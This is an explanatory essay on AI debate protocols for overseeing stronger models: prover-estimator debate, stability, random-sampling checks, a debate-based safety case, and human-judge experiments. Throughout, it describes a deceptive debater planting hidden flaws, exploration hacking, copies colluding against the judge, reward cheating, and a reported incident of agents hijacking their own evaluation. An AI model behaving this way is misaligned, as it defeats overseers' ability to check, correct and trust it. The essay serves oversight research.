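*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to keep the shorter, recursive debate. Bob could multiply two large primes he has chosen, then ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval, which he already knows. If the copy confidently says no when the answer is yes, Bob has shown that Alice claims knowledge she doesn't have. The copy must not be able to tell his number from the one in the real debate, or it could answer differently.

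A reader objected that the copy could say it doesn't know. The reply concedes that nobody has yet worked out how to state precisely when that answer should count against Alice's claims about the original number.

For some problems, Bob can't set such a test. The post gives the example of puzzles where the solver must find an input that a hash function maps to a required output. Bob can easily pick an input and compute its output. But if the required output is fixed in advance, finding even one puzzle with a known solution may be as hard as solving the puzzle Alice used to hide her lie.

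## Do the newer debate rules remove the hidden-flaw problem?

An obfuscated argument wins because Bob has to name the false step and can't, even when he knows there is one. Two newer sets of rules drop that requirement. In prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, Bob says how likely each step is to be false. In a protocol from October 2026, he picks a step at random, with odds he calculates from the structure of the argument.

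### Giving odds instead of naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. Under the current version of the rules, a debate runs like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that she is right. She earns a small bonus in proportion to that probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits her claim into subclaims.
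3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. He might say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
4. A program works out what these probabilities imply for the claim Alice has just split and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. Alice gains the difference if it lies in the direction she predicted and loses it if it lies in the other.
5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they go back to step 2 with that subclaim.
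6. After the last split, the judge rules on the one subclaim that remains. Alice gains or loses the difference between the ruling and Bob's figure.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. (The rules use random draws from Bob's probabilities, so these payments are averages.)

Suppose Alice claims that none of the 1,000 functions in a program has a bug. The program has crashed because of one faulty function, so both AIs know that her claim is false, but neither can tell which function it is. Alice divides the functions into ten groups of 100 and says that every group is clean. Under the older rules, Bob would have to pick the bad group. The newer rules let him say instead that exactly one group is bad and that each is equally likely to be the one, so every group has a 90 percent chance of being clean.

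These odds fit his earlier statement that the program certainly has a bug, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She can gain only by showing that 90 percent is wrong for a particular group. Suppose she picks group 4, says the figure is too low, and the judge rules on the whole group at once. She is right nine times out of ten, but she gains 0.1 when she is right and loses 0.9 when she is wrong, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says "too high."

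Splitting the group further doesn't help Alice. Bob gives each set of ten functions a 99 percent chance of being clean, and each single function a 99.9 percent chance. Her average gain is still zero, because she knows no more than Bob about where the bug is. The older rules rewarded her whenever Bob couldn't find the flaw, but these reward her only if she knows something about its location that his odds don't reflect.

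### Stability, or how far small errors can add up

Bob could also use those odds to cheat. Suppose the program has no bug, but Bob says it certainly has one and gives the same probabilities as before. He is completely wrong about the program, but he is off by only 10 percentage points on each group and 0.1 points on each function. If the judge inspects a function and finds it clean, Alice has shown only that Bob should have put the chance of its being clean at 100 percent instead of 99.9.

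The theorem about the protocol therefore needs a limit on how far small errors can add up. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ times ε, for every ε and every way the errors might coincide. If Alice claims that all ten groups are clean, one error in a randomly chosen group makes each answer wrong 10 percent of the time and the conclusion wrong every time, so ρ is 10.

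When a claim depends on a majority, ρ depends on the margin. The earlier example claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If 66 do, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If 17 of the 66, chosen at random, are wrong, each paper has about a 26 percent chance of being wrong and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 papers support the claim, one error is enough, and ρ is 50.

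The protocol compensates for Bob's small lies by multiplying the stakes by ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1, and the opening bonus is at most 1/256. If Bob lies early, either he returns to the truth later or the judge's ruling exposes him, and Alice then gains more than she has lost. An honest Alice earns an average reward of at least 1/256 against any Bob, however capable.

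In the clean-program example, the rules allow for a ρ of 4, but Alice's split has a ρ of 10. Bob's dishonest odds then reduce her reward from 1/256 to 1/1,000. Raising the allowance to 10 would protect her, but the reward for honesty would fall to 1/10,000. The AIs would then need about 1,000 debates before a flaw showed up in the results, and the judge could inspect all 1,000 functions with the same effort.

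### What the theorem promises, and to whom

The other half of the theorem limits what Alice can earn by lying. If she answers only some share of the questions correctly, a suitable Bob can hold her average reward to about that share of 1/256, so she earns most by being right. If both AIs play close to the best strategies the theorem describes, and Alice has stable arguments that she can answer in full, she is right on more than 1 − 5ε of the questions, where ε is now a small tolerance the designers choose. With a tolerance of 1 percent, that means more than 95 percent of the questions. This is an average, so any particular answer could still be wrong.

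Bob also needs more computation than Alice. With ρ at 4, each extra round multiplies the published upper limit on Bob's computation by more than 16, while a full search with ten subclaims per split grows only tenfold. Each extra subclaim in a split multiplies the limit by more than eight. For ten subclaims, three splits, a ρ of 4 and a tolerance of 1 percent, the formula for the limit gives about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> calls to Alice's model for each of Bob's moves, leaving out constant factors and the length of the question. For a split into 99 papers, one factor in the formula is 2<sup>297</sup>, or about 10<sup>89</sup>. Bob may often need far less computation than these limits allow, but nobody has proved that he can manage with less.

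The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find this Bob. The proof starts with a Bob who thinks every combination of answers is equally likely. Each step identifies a way Alice could tell his odds from the truth and adjusts the odds to remove it, until none is left. Each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, this procedure takes exponential time, and the team thinks this is probably unavoidable. The theorem therefore proves that a good Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him by some other means.

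The main theorem in the first preprint also contained an error in the definition of stability, which a revision corrected in July 2026. Bob originally estimated each subclaim assuming he knew the answers to the earlier ones, but in the revised version he gives probabilities for all combinations of answers together. The error stood for a year, which is a reason for caution about relying on a formal guarantee for a superhuman adviser.

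In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models under these rules. Their models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger models as the judge. They trained Bob on the correct answer to each subclaim, which makes his task easier than it would be on questions that people can't check. His accuracy stayed at around 60 percent with no upward trend, and Alice's reward stayed negative or close to zero. In one transcript, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim she was defending, and Bob assigned nearly everything a probability of about 50 percent.

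Guan and Hou say these results don't refute the theory. They blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theorem and how models learn, more than a lack of scale. But their models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. They also kept the debates short and didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

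### What if Alice planted the flaw?

In the example of the program that crashed, neither Alice nor Bob knew where the flaw was. Gurkenglas, a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what happens when Alice knows and Bob doesn't.

Suppose Alice planted the bug herself. She can lead the debate to the faulty function, say that Bob's 99.9 percent is too high, and receive a reward of 0.999 when the judge finds the bug. That is more than 250 times what an honest Alice can count on. The trick would give her away in a single debate, because the judge would see the bug, but training on these rewards would teach her to plant bugs and then reveal them, since that earns far more than writing clean programs.

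Irving replied that the theorem assumes Alice and Bob have the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of one model. Bob's strategy may also use Alice's model. Irving thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if he is similar to her and can see her reasoning or context. Irving summed up this requirement as "B knows what A knows". He accepts that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the argument in ways Bob can't defend against.

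So prover-estimator debate can handle a flaw that neither AI can find, but not one that only the deceiver can find. This is a severe limitation if the deceiver is the more capable AI, or if it acted earlier and kept no record that Bob can read.

### Does an unstable argument cost safety or only usefulness?

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as "required for usefulness, but not for safety". If Alice lies, Bob can keep her reward low whether or not her argument is stable. If she tells the truth but has only an unstable argument, she may be unable to earn the reward for honesty. People then miss a true answer without accepting a false one.

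In the comments, Beth Barnes, who ran into obfuscated arguments in the debates at OpenAI, praised the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also called the original paper's title a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related problems, asked why. He suggested that most people familiar with the problem hadn't realised it threatened only usefulness, so they should count the result as significant.

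Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. She said a judge could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part was telling the honest ones from the dishonest ones. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post.

Both sides are partly right. The theorem identifies a class of arguments that the judge can accept, which is better than rejecting every long, complicated argument. But that class doesn't include a proof that fails if any step is wrong, or the claim that all 1,000 clauses of a contract are fair. Barnes's physics debates depended on arguments of this type, although she acknowledges that the honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

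Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Irving pointed out that without this condition, people could make arguments stable with a trick like the one in sum-check, which extends the problem to numbers other than 0 and 1. The trick spreads any error over many subclaims, but Alice usually couldn't answer them.

We don't know how many real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that an argument can always be made stable if enough independent evidence supports each claim that people judge at the end. The method takes majority votes, as John von Neumann did to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. In practice, the evidence may not be independent, or there may be only one piece of it. Pfau suggested a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only the debaters can see the proof. He wasn't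 sure what would count as independent evidence in that test.

### Choosing a step by its weight in the argument

The protocol from Li and colleagues handles the same stable arguments without asking Bob for any probabilities about the truth. In each round:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. If her answers don't support what she claimed, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the figure is above a limit ρ that everyone agreed beforehand, she loses.
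3. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After the last round, the judge rules on the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the ruling.

Bob's draw works because a false conclusion needs enough false subclaims to support it. If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim when fewer than 50 do, at least 17 of those 66 answers are false. Even without knowing which ones are false, Bob can draw one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26 percent, of picking a false one.

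| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest false answers if she is lying | ρ | Chance that one draw finds a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 | 35% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

With a limit of 4, Alice can argue from 66 papers but not from 55. If only 55 papers support the claim, she loses even though she is telling the truth, unless she finds a more stable argument.

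In other arguments some subclaims matter more than others, so Bob shouldn't draw them all with the same probability. To find the right odds, he gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the total weight of all the subclaims as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This is a linear program, which computers can solve with standard methods. The smallest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity of Alice's answers, which equals ρ in the corrected definition of stability.

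For example, suppose a judge will accept that a payment took place if a receipt is genuine and most of nine witnesses confirm the payment. Alice says that the receipt is genuine and that all nine witnesses confirm. A forged receipt is enough to overturn her conclusion, so the receipt gets a weight of 1. Five false confirmations would also overturn it, so each confirmation gets a weight of 1/5. The weights add up to 2.8. Bob draws one item at random in proportion to its weight, so he draws the receipt 36 percent of the time and each confirmation 7 percent of the time. He then has a 36 percent chance of drawing something false whether the receipt is forged or five confirmations are false. If he gave all ten items the same chance, he would find a forged receipt only 10 percent of the time.

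In general, if Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would overturn it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. The total weight of all the subclaims is at most ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing one of the false answers, however Alice arranges them.

### How many debates does it take?

Bob has to draw a false subclaim at every level, so with three levels and a limit of 4, his chance of catching a lie is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. A single debate is therefore weak evidence, because a careful liar could win about 98 percent of the time. But over 191 debates, Bob has a 95 percent chance of catching her at least once, and over 878, her chance of escaping falls to one in a million. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full argument ends in 970,299 judgements, and the judge has to make only 191 of them for the 95 percent chance.

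With a limit of 50, the guaranteed chance falls to 1/125,000, and the judge would need about 374,000 debates for the same 95 percent. Raising the limit, ρ, lets Alice make more delicate arguments, but people have to do many more checks.

At a limit of 4, each extra level of depth also roughly quadruples the number of debates needed. With ten levels, the judge would have to rule on about three million final claims. That is far fewer than the roughly 10<sup>20</sup> in Alice's full argument, but still too many for anyone to run the protocol with people.

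The guarantee is otherwise stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It applies to every question separately, so Alice can't make up for wrong answers on a few questions by being right on the rest. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both sides. The guarantee holds even if Alice knows exactly where her lies are, because Bob's draw doesn't depend on anything she knows.

### Why better rules of this kind won't save much more

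Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better with the same arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box, or oracle. Suppose an argument has three levels, every split has a ρ of at least 4, and the conclusion is true. A checker asks a limited number of questions about the final claims. Some other set of human answers would make the conclusion false while differing from the real set only in places the checker is unlikely to ask about. If the checker misses those places, it gets the same answers whether the conclusion is true or false.

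A checker that is right at least 95 percent of the time, whichever set of answers is the real one, needs at least 58 questions when ρ is 4 and at least 112,500 when ρ is 50. The protocol uses 191 and about 374,000, only around three times as many. The limit holds even if the checker can read the whole argument, choose each question based on earlier answers, and talk with Alice for as long as it likes. Bob's guesses about what a person would say count as questions. Doubly-efficient debate is therefore also subject to the limit. The judge answers only one question, but Bob has to go through the whole argument to find that question.

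The proof assumes that the final questions are all different and that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others. But real human judgements follow patterns, so a lawyer who rejects one late fee will probably reject a similar one. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could use the inner workings of human judgement the way sum-check uses a written formula. They leave open whether weaker access would be enough, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on what Alice can compute.

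### Does the challenger have to be an AI?

In this protocol, Bob solves a linear program, compares a number with a limit and makes a random draw. Ordinary software could do this without understanding any papers. Li and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as one checker in their proof of the lower bound, though they still present Bob as a debater.

Replacing Alice's opponent with a program removes the problematic assumption in the earlier debate protocols that the opponent is as capable as Alice and wants to expose her. Yudkowsky's prediction that advanced AIs would cooperate against people does not apply here, since there is no second AI for Alice to cooperate with.

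The result is closer to sum-check than to the debate game of 2018. Like sum-check, it needs draws that Alice can't predict, made only after she has committed to all her answers. But a liar in sum-check almost never survives a round, while a liar here can survive up to three rounds in four, so the judge needs many debates.

The judge then has to trust Alice mostly on how she splits the claim. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on a simple rule for combining the subclaims, and that people can easily tell when a split is valid. Suppose there are 300 papers on the question, and Alice lists only 99, leaving out most of those that disagree with her. All 66 of the papers she relies on may support her claim exactly as she says, so the program can keep sampling from her list without finding a lie. A second AI that has read the other 201 papers could point out the omission, so an AI opponent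 may still be useful, but the judge would again depend on that opponent's honesty.

This weakness is probably common. UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step, such as working out what the question means before gathering evidence on it. A mistake there can invalidate every later step. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume everyone already knows the answers to these unstable steps, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

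The same team warns that an AI might offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. If all 66 papers use the same faulty data, every draw hits a bad paper. That makes the lie easier to catch if the judge can recognise the fault, but no number of draws will help a judge who can't.

The result also depends on the judge's final rulings. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the 2025 post, asked what would happen if people always found pleasant claims more probable than unpleasant ones. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to exploit this. Irving agreed that such a bias can make the result unsafe even if someone checks every branch of the argument, so the problem doesn't originate in the debate rules. UK AISI's list of open problems includes whether Bob could block questions that exploit a known bias.

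Even scattered errors can make the test unreliable, as they can with spot checks. With a limit of 4 and three levels, a careful liar may lose only 1.6 percent of her debates. An honest Alice might lose 1 percent because she and the judge sometimes disagree about a final claim. If the judge rejects her after a single loss, she has an 85 percent chance of being rejected within 191 debates. The judge could allow a few losses, but would then need around 4,300 debates to tell her from the liar with 95 percent reliability.

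## Will trained AIs play the honest part that the theorems need?

The theorems about debate describe players who already use their best strategies. A developer has to train models to play this way, and the proofs don't show that training will succeed. Irving and colleagues proposed self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself many times. After each debate, training makes the winning moves more likely and the losing moves less likely.

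Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examined what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained this way. Their May 2025 paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They call it a sketch because some of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

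### Training can stop too early

In the earlier example, a report has two parts and Bob has time to attack only one. Suppose Bob learned early in training to attack part 1 every time, and Alice learned to put her lies in part 2. She earns 1 in every debate and he loses 1. Bob would win if he attacked part 2, so this is not an equilibrium. But training reinforces only what a model tries, so if Bob never attacks part 2, he can't learn that he should. Alice has no reason to change either, since telling the truth would also earn her 1.

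Models vary their behaviour at random, so Bob may happen to try the better attack. If he tries it once in 10,000 debates, a million debates will include about 100 attempts, which training can reinforce. If he tries it once in 10 billion, a million debates have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including even one attempt.

Two debaters can therefore settle into a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either of them but a larger one would. The theorems need a global equilibrium, where no change of any size would help either debater. Buhl and colleagues say a developer would have to show that such an equilibrium exists for models with realistic computing power, and that training has levelled off close to it.

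A developer can see from the training records whether progress has levelled off. Showing that the equilibrium exists requires a proof, and for prover-estimator debate the published limits on Bob's computation are still far too large to be realistic. The evidence that training will find the equilibrium is even weaker. Computers can quickly solve Stackelberg games whose payoffs fit in a table, but no table could list every possible debate. Buhl and colleagues add that an AI may know many things only as rules of thumb, and that turning these into step-by-step arguments might make the arguments very large. Training did not find the equilibrium in Guan and Hou's small models, where Alice's reward never rose clearly above zero.

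### A debater that holds back

Bob might also avoid the winning attack on purpose. The proofs treat a training reward as if it were a payoff in game theory, which measures what a player wants. But a reward is a number that determines how training adjusts the model, and the trained AI might want something else.

Suppose Bob earns a reward of 1 for exposing a certain lie and −1 for staying silent, but wants people to believe the lie. Training compares his attempts and reinforces the ones that score higher. If Bob stays silent every time, all his attempts score −1, so there is no better attempt to reinforce and the low reward doesn't change him.

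In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that never uses a good counterargument because it doesn't want people to know about it. They think exploration hacking is the main way training could miss the equilibrium, though they say this is mostly a hunch. They don't know how to rule it out reliably and call this a major gap in their argument.

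One proposal is to seek an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. The practical advantage is that the developer only has to decide whether the model could score much higher than it does, rather than whether it is scheming, which is hard to define.

Buhl and colleagues suggest letting a model that the developer trusts make many attempts at the same task and keeping the best one. This gives a rough minimum for what the other model should be able to find. They also suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. But a weaker trusted model can't find arguments that are beyond it, and a Bob who was holding back before may keep doing so during the extra training. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a solution will require new methods for examining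 what happens inside a model.

### When both debaters are the same model

In the sketch, as in the 2018 proposal, the model plays both sides during training. This keeps the debaters evenly matched but also makes it easier for them to cooperate against the judge.

One reason is that the two debaters' rewards always add up to zero. A debater that cares only about its own score wants to win, but one that cares equally about its copy's score gets the same total whoever wins, so even a slight preference for having people believe the lie would determine what it does.

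Copies might also cooperate even if each cares only about itself. Suppose two AIs check each other's work, and each has told a lie that it wants people to believe. Each cell of the table gives the first AI's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second AI stays silent | Second AI exposes the first |
|---|---|---|
| First AI stays silent | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First AI exposes the second | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each AI does better by exposing the other, whatever the other does. If both do so, each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had stayed silent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and on the standard analysis both AIs expose each other, so the judge hears about both lies. But two copies in the same position will probably make the same choice. Without exchanging any messages, each may therefore reason that the only possible outcomes are 2 for both or 1 for both, and stay silent.

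Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The programmer George Hotz disagrees in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023). He thinks each AI would try to persuade the other to cooperate and then betray it. He expects AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices" instead of becoming more like formal systems. If he is right, two AIs from different developers would find it hard to verify each other's intentions. Copies of the same AI have less need to do this, since each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself.

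Buhl and colleagues list several possible flaws in their argument, including that copies of the model might coordinate without communicating. They also plan to use an AI that imitates a human judge, and note that it might misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the model being trained.

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their evaluation, as 80,000 Hours recounts in its introduction to Christiano's lecture series. The incident shows that a group of AI agents can undermine the test they are taking. It isn't evidence that debaters would collude, because these agents weren't debaters with opposed rewards.

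### The four claims of the safety case

Buhl and colleagues apply their argument to an AI agent that does research for an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. In perhaps 12 hours, it does what would take people one or two weeks and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. They mainly examine the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To argue that it won't, the company has to defend four claims.

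| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium | Training can find good play, and the model doesn't avoid exploring it |
| Near that equilibrium, the model is rarely wrong | The rules deal with obfuscated arguments, the arguments are stable, and the judgements have no large systematic errors |
| The error rate stays low when the model is in use | The company keeps judging and retraining the model on its real work |
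| A low error rate is enough for safety | A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm |

For the second claim, they compare debate with a procedure that would follow every argument and counterargument to its end and have a judge rule on each one. Nobody could run it in practice. The company would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are true.

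Buhl and colleagues doubt the second part in some cases. Researchers may be right that a project is promising without being able to prove it step by step, so debate could miss some truths. More seriously, prover-estimator debate doesn't let the opponent question an earlier copy of the speaker, so a false argument that uses a word in two senses could go undetected.

The third claim is needed because a model may behave differently once training is over. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of its Claude model on badly designed graded tasks. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tests unrelated to grading. When Anthropic said it would grade those tests and made the grader visible, the model misbehaved on them too. If bad habits can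 depend this much on whether a model thinks it is being graded, good habits might too, and a model could learn to be honest in debates without becoming honest in ordinary conversation.

Buhl and colleagues deal with this by never ending the training. The company continues to use debates to judge the agent's answers and actions while it works, and regularly retrains it with the same rewards as before. The company uses a finished paper only if it passes a series of debates.

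### Right 999 times in 1,000

The fourth claim is the hardest to defend when the AI is a deceiver, because a low error rate doesn't limit which questions it gets wrong. Suppose a company asks an AI adviser 1,000 questions in a year. For 999 of them, a wrong answer costs £10,000. The other is whether a new product is safe to sell, and a wrong answer costs £1 billion. The adviser answers all but one correctly, so its accuracy is 99.9 percent. If the error falls on a random question, the expected loss is about £1 million, but if the adviser chooses when to lie, it can lie about the product and the loss is £1 billion.

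Training creates little incentive to remove this lie. If Bob learned to expose it, Alice's reward on that question would fall from 1 to −1, but her average reward would fall by only 0.002. In an approximate equilibrium, each debater could still gain a small amount by changing strategy, up to a set tolerance. If that tolerance is 0.002 or more, the debaters count as in equilibrium even though Bob misses the one lie that matters. The average guarantee for prover-estimator debate is much looser, since 95 percent accuracy allows 50 wrong answers in 1,000.

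Testing doesn't help much either. A check of 100 random answers has a 10 percent chance of including the lie, and the tester would still have to recognise it.

Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to settings where single errors are tolerable. They use Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting, in which a few decisions can do only a little damage. Let L be the most damage one decision can do, and k the number of decisions before the company retrains the model. If the rewards are perfect, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than L × k × √T.

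For example, suppose L is £1,000 and k is 100. Leaving out constant factors, the limit is £10 million after 10,000 decisions, an average of £1,000 per decision. After a million decisions it is £100 million, or £100 per decision. The average falls because retraining keeps correcting the model. If L is £1 billion, the limit is not reassuring, because one lie can do the damage before anyone retrains the model.

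In the research example, Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run. Suppose a run has 2,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 percent and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The average run then has two bad actions. If errors happen independently, the chance of 20 or more in one run is less than one in ten trillion. But an agent could behave perfectly in nine runs and take 20 bad actions in the tenth, and the average would still be two per run. The company therefore needs a limit on bad actions that holds within every run. Judging actions as the agent works may help enforce that limit, and resetting the data centre makes it harder to spread a plan over several runs.

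The setting may also be less safe than it looks, because people will act on what the agent writes even though the data centre limits what it can do directly. If a paper concludes that the company's next AI system is safe, one well-placed error could matter enormously. Buhl and colleagues concede that their low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that earlier systems, used under careful conditions, can do the research needed to make later ones safe. They also think the errors that get past people might mostly be minor. That may be true of accidental errors, but a deceiver would look for serious errors that people would miss.

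### How far can anyone trust present training methods?

Paul Christiano helped invent both debate and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's ratings. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he called the available fixes for misbehaving AI "promising but partial" and said developers may need to slow down or stop. He thinks that if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, the chance of AI systems taking control from people would be roughly 50%, though he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion.

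According to Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures for 80,000 Hours, Christiano thinks present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He also thinks that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the same month, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

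This assessment is about AI training in general, and it has mixed implications for debate. The theorems assume a Bob who wants a high score, and such a Bob is less likely to pass up reward to protect Alice's lie. But he will also mislead the judge if that is an easier way to score, so his desire for a high score helps only if winning depends on being right.

Other researchers are more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, which appeared before the Hugging Face attack, quotes Leike's argument that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. In the same article, safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that people can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Both assume that early failures will be survivable, as the safety case does. Irving, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, debated Yudkowsky in August 2026 and strongly disagreed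 with his view that present institutions cannot make superhuman AI safe, according to gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*.

### Making collusion harder, or doing without an opponent

A developer could train Alice and Bob separately, ideally with different data and at different companies. Neither could then assume the other would make the same choice. The judge could also add more opponents. In the contract example, only one opponent needs to be honest and name the unfair clause, because the lawyer can check that clause without counting votes.

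But prover-estimator debate requires Bob to know what Alice knows, and a Bob trained by another company may not know about a flaw that Alice has planted. Doubly-efficient debate is better suited to separately trained opponents because Alice has to write out her whole argument, though that argument may be too long to produce.

Developers could also reward AIs for exposing collusion. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual silence gives each AI 2 and mutual exposure gives each 1. With a bonus of 2 for each exposure, mutual exposure would give each 3, so even copies that expect to make the same choice would do better by exposing each other. In a zero-sum debate, one AI's bonus has to come from the other. To reward both, the developer would have to change the game so that it is no longer zero-sum, and prove again that honesty wins.

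The bonus must not reward false accusations either. If an AI gains 9 when the judge upholds its accusation and loses 1 when the judge rejects it, accusing raises its expected reward whenever the chance of success is above 10 percent, and the judge may have to investigate many false alarms. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the chance must be above 90 percent, and the AI would keep quiet about many real cases. The scheme also requires that the judge can recognise proof of collusion and that the AIs respond to the reward. An AI that avoids exploring winning strategies could also avoid exploring the accusations that would earn the bonus.

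Protocols with one prover have no opponent for the prover to collude with. Their checks work equally well whether or not training makes Alice honest, though people lose a useful adviser if it doesn't.

The guarantees of these checks also apply to each claim separately, rather than only on average. So someone who asks the adviser 1,000 questions can check the most important one far more often than the others, if people have time to make the extra judgements.

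## What happened when real judges checked stronger models?

Since 2018, researchers have tested debate and related methods with real models and people. How to interpret the results depends on whether the judge lacked information or ability. A judge who has to answer a question about a story she hasn't read lacks information, and one accurate quotation may settle the matter. If she has read the story but can't follow the plot, she lacks ability, and quotations may not help. Experiments on judges who lack ability are more relevant to a superhuman deceiver, because it could mislead a judge who had every fact in front of her.

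### Judges who lacked information

In a small experiment in the 2018 paper that proposed debate, Irving and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge and showed it only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When two AIs argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. The debaters couldn't fake a pixel, so the judge's only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the whole image.

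In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University ran a similar test with human debaters. Samuel Bowman, who worked on the study, described it in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Members of the university's debate team argued over questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. The judges saw only short excerpts that the debaters chose. By the later stages, the judges picked the correct answer from two options about 84 percent of the time.

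The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges chose the right answer about 10 percentage points more often with debate, and the transcripts were about a third shorter. But after months of practice, the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 percent of questions.

Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with language models as debaters, and debate again beat consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, so debate may have helped judges find evidence more than evaluate it. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic to test judges who lacked ability. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) reports that debate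 did better than consultancy in that study but added little to what the judge could do alone.

Irving gives another reason for caution in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, software checked the debaters' quotations against the hidden story. The honest side still tended to win when the researchers switched this check off, even though honesty should have lost its advantage once the judge couldn't tell which quotations were invented. Irving infers that the models either lied badly or leaned towards telling the truth. If so, debate succeeded partly because of the debaters' limitations, which a better liar would not share.

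### Training a model to be easy to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, studied a gap in ability. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and repeated two steps:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that did so.

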